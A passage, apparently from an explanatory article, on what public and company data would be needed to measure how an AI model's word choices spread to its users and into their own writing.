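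Public data can't yet narrow the range much. OpenAI publishes the share of ChatGPT messages by broad topic, by age group and by whether users' first names are typically masculine or feminine, and researchers can download usage data. Figures like these can indicate who uses ChatGPT and for what, but not how often one person returns to the same contested subject or which words appear in the answers.

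The most useful figure would be how often the assistant's term differs from the user's. If it rarely does, the other quantities matter little. The next most useful would be how often a typical user asks about a given subject in a month. If the effects of single words fade as quickly as those of the Dutch news articles, they would barely accumulate in someone who asks less than once a month.

Researchers would also need to know how often people copy an assistant's text into their own posts and emails, since the network model depends on it. They could survey those people about what else they read on the subject. Companies could count the copying automatically and release only totals for large groups. The study of ChatGPT use that the United Nations University describes already worked this way, reporting results only for groups of at least 100 users.
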